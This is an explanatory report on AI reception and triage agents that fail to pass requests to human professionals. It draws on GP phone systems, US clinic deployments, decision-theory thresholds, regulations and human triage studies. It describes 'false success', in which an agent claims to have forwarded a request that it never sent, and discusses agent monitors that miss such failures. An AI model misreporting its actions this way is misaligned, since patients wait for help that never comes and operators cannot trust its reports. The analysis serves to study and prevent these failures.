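# When AI agents fail to pass requests on to human professionals

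## What a silent drop is and where requests get lost

AI agents are programs built on language models that can hold a conversation and carry out tasks in other software. Medical practices, public offices and companies now use them to answer phones, read messages and sort tickets. Much of that work is *triage*, which means sorting requests by urgency and by who should handle them. An agent handles some requests itself, for example by booking an appointment, and *forwards* others, meaning it sends them to a human who can act on them. To *escalate* a request is to forward it as urgent, or because the agent is not able or allowed to handle it.

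A *silent drop* is a request that should have reached a human professional but did not, and that produced no error, alert or notice to anyone able to correct it. Human receptionists drop requests too, but when an agent answers the phone, the same fault can recur on every similar call, and the staff who might have noticed it are no longer on the line.

### One call in five steps

A patient in South Yorkshire, England, needed a doctor the same day. An app had offered her an appointment a week away, so she rang her GP surgery (a general medical practice). The automated receptionist kept repeating itself and failed to recognise what she said. She was in serious pain and ended up in tears. After she explained her symptoms, the system directed her to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster, the local patient watchdog, describes the case in *Talking to a computer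 when you ring your GP* (2026) and points out that the surgery's figures record it only as an answered call.

Healthwatch also describes how such a call should go. The system asks why the patient is ringing, lets the patient answer in ordinary words, puts some further questions and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads it and decides what happens next, and clinical decisions stay with a GP. For a request to get through, five things have to happen in turn:

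1. The agent understands the request, that is, it turns the caller's speech into a correct account of what the caller wants.
2. The agent recognizes that the request needs a human.
3. The agent sends it.
4. The system delivers it to a place where the right person will look.
5. A professional acts on it.

The patient in pain ran into trouble at the first step. The most common complaint Healthwatch heard about Emma, a system used at several surgeries in the area, was that it had trouble with the Yorkshire accent. One caller could not get her answers across in four separate calls. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes another who hung up and did not bother trying to book. A woman recovering from a stroke had fragmented speech and needed to use speakerphone because she could hold the handset with only one hand, but the system asked her not to use speakerphone. She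 moved to a different practice, and her old surgery has since withdrawn the system, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that it trained the system on many different accents, that callers can request a human at any point, and that over nine in ten patients say the service has improved. That last figure is hard to weigh without knowing whom the company asked, because patients who hung up in the first minute may never have had the chance to answer.

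A plausible misunderstanding can do more harm than an obvious one, because the remaining steps then process the wrong request as normal. This is why such systems may ask callers to spell the names of medicines in the phonetic alphabet. Healthwatch accepts the safety reason but notes that the burden falls mostly on people with strong accents or with names uncommon in English.

The second step fails when the agent records the request correctly but misjudges its urgency. *Under-triage* means rating a request as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* is the reverse. An agent can also judge the urgency correctly without involving a human professional. The system that directed the patient to A&E had apparently registered serious symptoms, and A&E may have been the right place for her, but nothing in the surgery's figures would have prompted anyone to check whether she went.

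Settings matter as well as the model's judgement. Each surgery chooses how many times a caller must ask for a person before getting one, and which phrases transfer the call immediately. Suppliers told Healthwatch that callers who say they have no smartphone or internet do not automatically get a person, although a surgery can arrange it. Most surgeries had never thought to check. If the agent sends such a caller a link, the request ends there, even though the software is working as configured.

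An agent sends a request by creating it in the practice's software, but a language model can write "I have passed this on to the doctor" without doing so. This is a *false success*, in which an agent says it completed an action but the system's records show that it did not.

A request can fail to arrive even when it is sent successfully. For example, a new records system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs put clinical orders in a queue that clinicians did not know existed. *Agentic Impact for Intake and Beyond* (2026), published by MGMA, the US association of medical practice managers, advises buyers to check whether an agent creates the item that staff work from, "not just a note or inbox item". One British product, described in Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices*, enters the caller's answers directly into the practice's workflow. This removes one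 place where the answers could get lost, but staff still have to review them.

A request may reach an inbox and go unread. In MGMA's survey of 302 practice leaders, 70% reported some instability in front-office staffing, mostly high turnover or frequent vacancies. The sending software still registers an unread request as delivered. The handoff is complete only when there is an *acknowledgement*, which is a signal that the recipient has taken the request on. That signal has to come from the recipient, not the sending software.

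### Silent to whom

The patient who hung up knew that her call had failed, but her surgery had no sign of it. She could have rung again, but the same system would have answered, so knowing about the fault did little to correct it. The definition therefore depends on whether people *able to correct it* noticed the failure, not on whether anyone did.

False success is worse in this respect because it also keeps the caller from raising the problem. A patient who believes that a doctor has her message will wait, perhaps for days, instead of trying another route. The professional knows only about the requests that arrive. The operator (the practice or company that runs the agent) often has the best chance of finding out, since it may have transcripts of every call, but a drop can still go unnoticed for months if nobody reads them.

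Several other failures look similar to the patient but are not silent drops. An agent that says openly that it cannot help, and names someone who can, has refused a request without losing it. A caller can hear a busy signal or a call ringing unanswered, and the telephone system can count it. These visible failures are common. Of MGMA's respondents, 59% receive at least 301 calls per business day, and 36% leave at least 11% of calls unanswered or in voicemail at peak times. Voicemail is a borderline case, since a message that nobody plays is a silent drop. A fair judgement of an agent has to compare its drops with these failures. One surgery that Healthwatch followed brought in its system because not getting through on the phone was always its patients' top complaint, and the surgery reports that the system is working well.

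A slow reply is also different from a silent drop. Staff at Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, found that some patients waiting for callbacks needed attention sooner. Their requests had reached the clinic, so a nurse looking at the list could have moved them up. A delay becomes something like a drop only when nobody is watching the list or the reply comes too late to be useful.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses drops

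When a program crashes or a message bounces, the software writes a record that engineers can count and set an alarm on. When an agent never sends the message, there is no bounce to record, and the doctor's inbox looks the same as it would on a quiet day.

Monitoring designed for agents has a related gap. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behavior, flags anomalies as they happen, and either halts the agent or escalates to a human. This suits an agent that is about to delete a database or send money to the wrong account. But a polite call that ends with an appointment booked for next week contains no anomalous action to flag, even if the agent failed to forward a request it should have passed on. The framework also ties the need for monitoring to the stakes, and it treats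 scheduling as low-stakes and anything that affects a person's health as high-stakes. A call to book a medical appointment can be both, and the stakes may not be clear until the caller mentions chest pain.

A second AI system could read each transcript and judge whether a human should have seen the request. That would help, but it repeats the judgement that failed the first time. If the speech recognition software misheard the caller because of their accent, the second system would read the same faulty transcript.

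The usual service figures can even point the wrong way. *Containment* is the share of calls or chats that end inside the automated system without reaching a person, and many operators want it high. The patient who hung up in tears raises it. Complaints are no reliable corrective either, since, as Healthwatch observes, patients who change surgery vanish from the complaints figures, and almost nobody counts the callers who give up. (Its own evidence leans in the opposite direction, because people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong. It establishes that these failures happen and gives no rate.)

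People notice that a request is missing only if they expected it to arrive. Operators can create that expectation with a *seeded test request*, a made-up request whose correct handling they already know. They send it through the live system and check whether it arrives.

### How small losses add up

Suppose that an agent understands every request correctly, and that the last four steps succeed 95%, 98%, 99% and 97% of the time. The share of requests that get all the way through is

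0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.894,

so about 11% of the requests that needed a human are lost. Out of 1,000 such requests, 50 fail at recognition, 19 at sending, 9 at delivery and 28 at the last step. Perfect recognition would still leave a loss of about 6%. If understanding also succeeded only 95% of the time, the loss would rise to about 15%.

Each percentage here applies to the requests that reached that step. An operator who measures the steps separately, on different sets of calls, can multiply the results only if failures at one step are unrelated to failures at the next. They may well be related, because a rambling call is probably harder both to classify and to write up. If so, the same calls tend to fail at both steps, and multiplying overstates the total loss. Some losses aren't silent, because a failed delivery sometimes triggers an error message.

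Recognition deserves a closer look, because it involves two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share the system flagged out of the requests that needed a human. *Specificity* is the share it left unflagged out of the requests that did not. Take 1,000 requests, of which 200 need a human, and an agent with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% (all invented figures):

| | Agent flags it for a human | Agent closes it itself | Total |
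|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a human | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Did not need a human | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The 730 requests in the middle column form the *unforwarded pile*, which contains every request that the agent closed or answered itself. Ten of them, or one in 73, are drops of recognition, and no person sees them. The 80 needless flags are a nuisance, but a person sees each one that arrives and can tell that it was needless.

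Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent flags the right requests. The agent in the table handles 910 of 1,000 requests correctly, or 91%. An agent that never flagged anything would still score 80%, with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of zero.

A reviewer who read all 730 closed requests would also miss every request that was lost after the agent recognized it. If the later steps work as well as in the first example, that is about 11 of the 190 flagged requests. They may sit in the wrong queue or an unread inbox.

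### How widely such agents are in use

On November 17, 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) expanded Amazon Connect Health, its service for clinics and health systems. The agents can now handle appointments, prescription refills and patient-portal password resets (Pennic, 2026, *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*). Patients can deal with several of these in one call, even outside office hours. AWS told Kayser (2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*) that the agents give no clinical advice and that calls involving urgent concerns, frustration or a request for a human go to staff. These sensible rules all depend on the first two steps. The South Yorkshire patient, who was using a different system, was both in urgent need and distressed. Temple Health in Philadelphia, an early customer, says the service has verified patients' identities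 on thousands of calls a week since June.

Most usage figures come from companies that sell the agents. Vocca, which makes phone agents for medical practices, says it handles more than a million patient calls a month across 15,000 practitioners (Pennic, 2026, *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents*). The closest to an independent count is MGMA's spring 2026 survey, in which 17% of practice leaders were piloting or already using automation for phones or faxes. But a vendor of such agents supported the survey, and four in five respondents came from independent practices, so it is weak evidence about large hospital systems. Broader surveys give much higher numbers because they count other uses. Harrop (2026) reports an August poll in which AI played some role in patient visits at 83% of US medical groups. But an earlier MGMA poll (2025) found that groups adding or expanding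 AI mostly chose tools for clinical notes and documentation, followed by scheduling and patient communication.

The Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). Some of the diverted calls may have gone to other staff or reached a nurse later. If most of them were questions about parking and appointment times, the nurses had more time for patients who needed them. But the same reduction would appear if the agent was failing to pass on calls about fevers during chemotherapy. Someone would have to review the diverted calls to tell which happened.

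## Rules and theory for deciding which requests must reach a human

To count the requests an agent failed to pass on, an operator first has to decide which ones it should have passed on. Some kinds of request should reach a person however confident the agent is that it could handle them alone. For the rest, the decision depends on how likely the request is to need a human, and on how bad it would be to pass on a request needlessly or to keep back one that needs a human.

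### Requests to forward whatever the agent's confidence

Five kinds of request belong on the first list:

1. Danger to life, such as chest pain, signs of a stroke or talk of suicide. The agent should tell the caller at once how to reach the emergency services. It should also alert someone at the organization, because the caller may not ring them.
2. A plain request for a person. Callers know things about their own situation that the agent has not asked about, and asking for a human may be the only sign they give.
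3. A matter that the law reserves to a licensed professional, such as changing the dose of a prescription drug. The agent may know the right answer, but it has no licence to give it.
4. A complaint or dispute that triggers a legal duty. When a bank customer says "I never made that payment", a deadline may start to run.
5. An action beyond the agent's authority, such as a refund above its limit. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, an assistant planning a business trip proposes a budget of $4,000 and asks for approval before it books anything. A request outside the agreed limits needs a person who can extend them.

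Fixed rules like these have drawbacks. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it intends for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to rules. They make an exception where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Emergency calls plausibly meet both conditions. But Askell and colleagues also warn that a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about helping. A rule that forwarded every mention of pain would carry a similar risk, which is a reason to keep the list short.

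With the list, the agent no longer has to decide whether a possible stroke is worth a nurse's time, but it still has to notice that "my arm's gone funny" may describe one.

Depending on the circumstances, a request may also need to go to a human in three other situations. The agent may be unsure what the caller wants or how to handle the request. It may have failed repeatedly, for example by asking for a date of birth three times without getting a usable answer. Or the caller may be unable to use the system, like the stroke survivor in South Yorkshire whose speech was fragmented. The agent may then have no idea what the request is about, which is itself a reason to forward it, because illness and disability often cause this difficulty.

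### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer, which on a phone call comes at both the start and the end, and "clear instructions describing how a patient may contact a human", as reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. FPF, a US privacy think tank, expects the human-contact rule to help patients avoid "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending people back to itself.

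The law leaves two gaps that matter for silent drops. First, it does not apply to messages about appointment scheduling or billing, according to Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024). Booking appointments is a large part of what phone agents do, and such calls can turn out to be clinical. Second, the practice has to give instructions, but the section sets no test of whether a patient who follows them gets through. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and Morgan Lewis reports that they planned to take complaints through their websites, but a false success is unlikely to lead to a complaint.

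The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems rather than for how individual messages are handled. It lists as high-risk any AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, along with "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Providers have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and the organizations using the systems have to assign that oversight to competent people. These duties were originally to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027. It is unclear which agents the triage category covers. One that only books routine appointments probably falls outside it, while one that decides which callers belong in an emergency department looks much closer to triage.

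Some consumer laws go further and give people a right to reach a human. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026, lets consumers obtain human intervention when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, both before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 bars large companies from relying on automated answering alone. These rights support the second item on the list, but callers have to know they need a person and ask for one.

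US banking law comes closest to addressing an AI agent's failure to pass on a request. In a June 2023 report on chatbots, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that a chatbot may fail to recognize that a customer is disputing a transaction, and that the bank may then break the law. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a customer can report an error by phone, and the bank generally has ten business days to investigate. For lost cards and unauthorized transfers, customers have given notice once they have taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the information. Someone who reports a stolen card to the bank's own chatbot has a good argument that they have taken those steps. If so, the bank bears the cost of losing the message, which gives it a reason to look for lost messages. A medical practice may not have that reason.

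### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Most operators write instructions for a language model that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has already trained to behave in certain ways, so the developer's rules set a minimum for what the agent does.

Anthropic intends Claude to follow an operator's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. For instance, an airline can tell it not to discuss the weather. But Askell and colleagues list some defaults that hold regardless of what the operator says. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. When there is a risk to human life, it should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information. It also should not follow an operator's instructions if doing so would keep users from help they urgently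 need.

The first of these defaults helps the caller because it can lead the agent to refuse a request openly instead of silently dropping it. The emergency default also protects the caller, but it doesn't inform the operator's staff. The system that directed the South Yorkshire patient to A&E would have satisfied the emergency default. An operator that wants its staff to know has to instruct the agent to tell them and build a channel for it to do so.

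OpenAI made a similar change on August 18, 2026, when it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If a teenage user is at imminent risk, the model is meant to urge them to contact emergency services or crisis resources, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. This too is advice to the user and doesn't involve a message to anyone else.

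A duty to forward requests to a human does not fit easily into OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, whereas a duty to forward requires the agent to act. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also counted sending emails among the side effects an assistant should minimize. An agent with no explicit instruction to contact staff might therefore fail to forward a request when it should. Operators can avoid this by stating that the agent is always authorized to forward requests.

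Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that real use produces unusual cases that appear only at scale, and no training can fully cover them. It also points out that a model rarely knows what safeguards exist outside the conversation. An agent that has created a task for the duty doctor usually cannot tell whether anyone is on duty.

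### A cost threshold for the remaining requests

Most requests don't clearly fall into any of the five kinds. For example, a caller might ask whether it is normal to feel dizzy on a new medication. Decision theory offers a simple rule for such cases.

Let p be the probability that the request needs a human, F the cost of a needless forward and M the cost of a miss. If the agent forwards the request, it makes a mistake only when no human was needed, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it closes the request itself, the expected cost is pM. Forwarding is cheaper when

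pM > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Only the ratio between the two costs matters:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless forward | Forward when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 200 times | 0.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

A ratio of 200 is not extreme for a possible heart attack. If a needless forward takes three minutes of a nurse's time, 200 of them waste ten hours, and few people would say that failing to pass on a possible heart attack does less harm than that. But 200 is far too high for a lost request to correct an address.

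So an agent can be wrong to close a request even when it is fairly confident, and usually right, that such requests are routine. At a ratio of 200, an agent that is 99% sure no human is needed should still forward the request.

The rule also gives a way to judge a whole agent. The invented agent in the earlier table handled 1,000 requests, made 80 needless forwards and missed 10 of the 200 requests that needed a human. At M = 200F, those mistakes total 80F + 2,000F = 2,080F. Forwarding all 1,000 requests would have produced 800 needless forwards and no misses, for a total of 800F, so by this measure the practice would have been better off forwarding everything. To beat that at the same specificity, the agent would need a sensitivity above 98.2%. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a needless forward, the original agent's total would be 180F, well below the 800F for forwarding everything.

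The derivation assumes that every forwarded request gets dealt with. If this happens only with probability a, forwarding prevents only that share of the harm, and the threshold becomes F / (F + aM). With the earlier success rates for sending, delivery and action (98%, 99% and 97%), a is about 0.94 and the threshold rises only from 0.50% to 0.53%. If staff overlook half of what they receive, the threshold doubles to about 1%. But it would be a mistake to forward fewer requests for this reason without also getting staff to read more of what they receive.

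### Allowing for human error and limited expert time

Computer scientists have studied a related problem since the 1950s under the name *reject option*. A program that sorts items into categories may reject an item, leaving it to a person. C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis gave the standard rule for when to do this. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for a rejection, the program should reject whenever its confidence in its best answer is below 1 − d. With d = 0.1, it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%.

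The reject option covers requests that the agent forwards because it is uncertain, but not those on the must-forward list, which the agent has to pass on even when it is certain what the caller wants. It also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of how well the person who receives the request can handle it.

*Learning to defer*, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed in 2018, takes the human's mistakes into account. The system learns when a particular human is likely to do better than it, and passes on those cases. Suppose an agent gets 90% of billing questions right and staff get 95%, while on insurance codes the agent gets 80% right and staff get 70%. A reject rule that required 85% confidence would send staff the insurance codes, which they handle worse than the agent, and keep the billing questions, which they handle better. Learning to defer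 would do the opposite, if the improvement on billing justified the staff time.

To learn which requests to pass on, the system needs examples in which both the agent and a human dealt with the same kind of request. Requests that the agent closed usually have no human decision to learn from. If an agent has always closed messages about dizziness, its developers have no evidence of what a nurse would have done with them. Someone has to send nurses a sample of the messages the agent would otherwise close, and pay for the nurses' time. Comparing the agent's accuracy with a human's is also irrelevant where the law reserves the decision to a professional.

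Both approaches can include a penalty for using human time, but in their basic form they treat each request separately, ignoring that the next one may need the same nurse. *Gatekeeper models* account for this shared demand. A gatekeeper is a cheaper worker, or a chatbot, who resolves what it can and passes the rest to an expert. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, built such a model after interviewing executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs help desks for universities.

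In the model, a human agent works through an ordered list of possible solutions, each with a duration and a chance of success. After each failed attempt, the agent can try the next solution, make a *warm transfer* (staying with the customer and passing the details on to the expert) or make a *cold transfer* (sending the customer to the next channel without any context). The best choice depends on which attempt has just failed, how many customers are arriving and whether an expert is free. In a version with a waiting room, a simple rule of transferring customers once the room is half full came close to the best possible result.

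That rule makes sense for a human agent, who keeps others waiting by spending longer on one caller. A chatbot can talk to almost any number of people at once, so it has little reason to rush them, and the expert's time is the scarce resource. Dada and colleagues also surveyed customers and found that they prefer warm transfers even if they have to wait longer. Chatbots typically can't provide these, so the customer has to start again with the human, which gives the details of a forwarded request another chance to get lost.

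The model is less helpful for understanding who gets lost. Its objective is to maximize the firm's profit, and the firm earns revenue when it resolves a customer's problem. Customers who arrive while the agent is busy leave at once, but those whom the agent admits stay until their problem is solved. The model therefore doesn't account for patients like the woman in South Yorkshire who ended her call in tears, and an operator who used its optimal policy as a guide to patient safety would be assuming that the failure that matters most here never happens.

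### Uncertain probabilities, disputed costs and too many forwards

The threshold is easy to compute once p, F and M are known, but in practice an operator knows none of them well.

The probabilities may be *miscalibrated*, meaning that they do not match how often the predicted event happens. Suppose that an agent assigns a probability of 0.3% to each of 1,000 requests, of which 2% need a human. It closes all of them, because 0.3% is below the 0.5% threshold, and 20 people who needed help don't get it. At M = 200F this comes to 4,000F, against 980F for forwarding all the requests. An error of a fraction of a percentage point would hardly matter if the threshold were 50%, but at 0.5% it can turn a good decision into a bad one.

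To be 95% confident that a group of requests lies below such a low threshold, a reviewer would have to read about 600 of them without finding one that needed a human. The operator would have to repeat this for each group that might differ, such as callers with strong accents, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Many agents do not produce a probability at all. They choose between answering and forwarding, and the threshold is implicit in their training and instructions.

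People also disagree about the costs, partly because different people bear them. A needless forward takes the practice's time, while most of the harm from a miss falls on the patient. Suppose the full cost of a miss is 200F, but the practice expects to bear only a tenth of it, through complaints and claims. It will behave as if M were 20F and set its threshold at about 4.8%. Requests with a probability of needing a human between 0.5% and 4.8% will stay with the agent, although forwarding them would be better if the patient's interests counted in full. A containment target also pushes the threshold up.

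But the practice's side of the argument deserves some weight. A nurse who spends three minutes on a needless forward can't spend them on another patient, who may be seriously ill. In an overstretched clinic, F therefore includes some of that patient's risk as well as the nurse's wages. An argument for forwarding nearly everything shouldn't treat F as a trivial administrative expense.

The more serious objection to a very low threshold is that people stop reading carefully when almost everything they receive is needless. Suppose the rule requires forwarding another 1,000 requests, each with a 0.6% chance of needing a human. On average, this rescues 6 requests, worth 1,200F, but adds 994 needless forwards. The net gain is 206F, about the same as preventing a single miss. If staff already receive the 190 genuine requests from the earlier example, and the extra reading makes them overlook just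 two of those, the practice is worse off than before.

The formula treats each forward as independent of the others, but each needless forward slightly reduces the attention that staff give to everything else. The right threshold is therefore higher than F / (F + M), by an amount that depends on the staff. Nobody can derive that amount from first principles, so an operator has to observe how often staff miss genuine requests as the number of forwards rises.

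### Ways to forward fewer requests without missing more

The agent can ask one more question before deciding. Imagine 1,000 callers who mention dizziness, of whom 30 need a human. Under the rule, a 3% chance of needing a human is high enough to forward them all, including the 970 who don't need one. Suppose the agent first asks whether they have fainted or had trouble speaking. Of the 140 who say yes, 28 need a human, and of the 860 who say no, 2 do. If each needless forward counts as a loss of F and each miss as 200F, forwarding only the callers who say yes gives a loss of 112F for needless forwards and 400F for the two misses. The total is 512F, compared with 970F for forwarding everyone.

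The question therefore reduces the total loss by 458F, as long as people stay on the line to answer it. If three of the 30 callers in need give up because of it, that adds 600F, which more than cancels the reduction. The agent also has to understand the reply, and understanding callers may be what it is failing to do. Askell and colleagues include unnecessary clarifying questions among the signs of overcaution they want Claude to avoid, though they are referring to simple tasks. A sensible limit is one or two questions. If life may be at risk, the agent should first tell the caller how to get emergency help.

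Some after-hours answering services let callers decide whether their calls are urgent. The service then doesn't have to judge urgency, but this relies on callers knowing how ill they are.

Sorting requests into queues by urgency also protects staff attention. A possible stroke should interrupt someone immediately. A question about side effects can go into a list that a nurse reads within the hour, and a request that is very probably routine can go into a batch for the end of the day. Reading a short summary in a batch may take 20 seconds instead of three minutes, so F falls to a ninth and staff can review many more requests. Batching works only if the delay does little harm. A stroke reported in the evening batch would reach a human too late to be useful. Each queue also needs a named person who reads it, to avoid repeating what happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians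 did not know that a queue existed.

The operator can also move some decisions from the language model to ordinary code that runs on every call. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a deployed customer service agent that works this way. The language model proposes whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand over to a human. A separate program counts the clarifying questions and determines when they must stop, so the model cannot keep questioning a customer indefinitely.

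Rules outside the model can hold requests back as well as pass them on. In this system, a customer's words may suggest a handover, but the program decides whether one is appropriate based on the state of the conversation, not on a single keyword. That may prevent needless transfers, but depending on the settings it may also delay a customer who has plainly asked for a person. After launch, reviewers judged the new system accurate in 89.52% of sampled cases, compared with 79.00% for its predecessor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet comprehensively labelled whether the agent chose the right action, so we can infer little from the improvement about how many customers should have reached a human and didn't.

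*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a system that answers follow-up questions from patients in China. Healink begins with an emergency check, which is meant to intercept life-threatening messages before any other part of the system handles them. This order is sensible because later steps then cannot override the warning. The main evaluations, on 400 and 85 real cases, scored the quality of the answers but did not report the emergency check's sensitivity (the share of emergencies it catches), which a clinic would need to know.

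Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a second program that monitors the agent and calls in a human when the agent repeats itself (for example, by attempting the same action more than three times), takes unusually long, or has a complex or high-stakes task. In a test, 75.8% of 512 runs succeeded without the monitor and 83.6% of 517 runs succeeded with it. However, the monitor handed over only three runs, and only one of those succeeded, so handovers cannot explain most of the improvement. The average run also lasted well under a thousandth of a second, which is too short for a conversation or even a call to a typical language model. The triggers are reasonable, but this experiment is very weak evidence that they work.

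A rule that searches the transcript for "chest pain" misses a caller who says an elephant is sitting on his chest, as well as callers whose words the speech recognition got wrong. It works best as an addition to the model's judgment, so that either can forward the request. Other rules do not depend on the transcript. For example, one phone key can always connect the caller to a person, or the system can create a callback task whenever a caller hangs up before the agent has established what they want. Such rules may be the only ones that help callers the agent cannot understand.

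## Studies of telephone triage by people

For decades, researchers have measured how well people decide which callers need a doctor. The closest precedent for an AI receptionist is the after-hours answering service, where staff who are not clinicians answer calls when a practice is closed.

### Calls held back in Denver

In late 2001, researchers phoned doctors' offices in Denver, Colorado, in the evening and asked who decided whether to contact the doctor on call. About two-thirds of the offices used an answering service, and 93% of those left the decision to the patient. The person who answered asked whether the matter was an emergency and held the call back if the patient said no.

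At one family practice, patients made 2,835 clinical calls outside office hours in a year, and the service held back 288 of them, or about 10%. One caller had chest pain running down the left arm, and another was 41 weeks pregnant and leaking fluid. Four family doctors later read the 288 messages without knowing that the service had held them back, and marked the ones they would have wanted to hear about immediately. On average they marked half, but one doctor marked 22% and another 77%.

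Those percentages correspond to 63 and 222 calls. The service wrongly held back between 2% and 8% of the year's clinical calls, depending on which doctor's judgment is used. The doctors probably disagreed partly because some messages contained little more than "please call". Nobody reviewed the 2,547 calls that went through, so the arrangement's sensitivity is unknown. If half of those calls needed a doctor at once, the sensitivity was about 90%.

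Hildebrandt, Westfall and colleagues (2006), in *Harm Resulting from Inappropriate Telephone Triage in Primary Care*, looked up what had happened to the callers. They found complete data for 119 of the 288. Three had suffered clinical harm, and the delay had prolonged pain or discomfort for 31, from conditions such as untreated fractures and kidney stones. Two-thirds needed no more treatment than they would have anyway. One of those harmed was a 62-year-old man whose doctor had told him to ring about high blood sugar. He came to the office the next day with undiagnosed diabetes, and staff sent him to the emergency department.

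The harm rate of 3% could be too low or too high. For 37 of the 119 callers, the charts did not contain enough information to judge the outcome, and 3 out of the remaining 82 would be nearly 4%. The researchers could see records from only one hospital, and some charts were missing because the patient had died. Their coding was also debatable. They recorded discomfort for a 16-year-old who rang about pelvic pain eight months into her pregnancy, had a caesarean for an infection and spent four days in hospital afterwards. On the other hand, they did not compare these callers with ones who got through to the doctor, so some of the harm might have happened anyway. A broken ankle, for example, hurts for a while even if the caller reaches the doctor.

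The messages from most of these calls were delayed rather than silently dropped, because the service faxed them to the practice the next morning. But 29 of the faxes had no name on them, so staff could not have known whose records to check. Half of the 119 patients saw a doctor at the practice within two weeks, so many of them may have corrected the failure themselves.

The practice then had the service forward every clinical call, which added one or two calls a night. By the decision-theory threshold, this seems to have been a good trade. Based on the judgments of the doctor who marked only 22% of the messages, forwarding them all is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a needless call. If only the three callers with clinical harm count, a miss has to be more than about 39 times as bad, assuming that a prompt call would have prevented the harm. That still seems an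 easy condition to meet when a needless call means a doctor loses a few minutes' sleep.

### Following callers to hospital

England's NHS 111 line assesses many callers twice. A call handler without clinical training works through scripted questions on a computer and passes about half of all callers to an urgent care provider. A clinician there, usually a nurse, typically rings back and assesses the caller again. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage*, matched 98,946 twice-assessed calls to hospital records. They found that 21% of the patients went to an emergency department or began a hospital stay within 24 hours of the clinician's assessment.

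Both assessments end in a level of urgency, so sensitivity and specificity depend on which level is the cutoff. In the table, callers count as having needed urgent care if they visited an emergency department. The two-hour figures are calculated from the call counts that Sexton and colleagues report.

| Line drawn at care within | Measure | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Sensitivity | 93.5% | 80.4% |
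| 2 hours | Sensitivity | 78% | 49% |
| 2 hours | Specificity | 30% | 87% |
| 1 hour | Specificity | 65.4% | 97.7% |

Of the callers who were admitted to hospital, call handlers rated 94.1% as needing care within six hours, and clinicians rated 81.5% that way. The handlers missed fewer patients because they rated so many callers as urgent. They judged that 71% of the callers in the study needed care within two hours, while the clinicians judged that only 20% did.

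The clinicians were not necessarily less safe. More than two-thirds of the people who went to an emergency department went home without being admitted, and many of them probably did not need to go. A clinician may also have arranged for a doctor to examine the patient that day, and that doctor may have sent the patient to hospital. In the matched records, this looks like a miss, although the patient ended up in the right place. There is also a bias in the other direction, because patients are likely to go to hospital when a clinician tells them to, and the clinician's rating then looks correct even if the patient was not seriously ill.

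Sexton and colleagues counted a call as potential under-triage if the clinician rated the patient as able to wait more than six hours and the patient was then admitted to hospital or needed very urgent care on arrival at the emergency department. This happened in 1.7% of all calls. But among patients who were admitted, clinicians had rated 18.6% as able to wait that long. Most of those patients (63%) went home within a day.

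Potential under-triage depended more on which clinician took the call than on anything about the patient. After adjusting for age, symptoms and other factors, Sexton and colleagues estimated that the odds of a potentially under-triaged admission differed about sixteenfold between clinicians near the two ends of the range, although all used the same software. The odds were also 1.66 times as high in calls shorter than five minutes as in calls of 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because the clinicians skipped questions.

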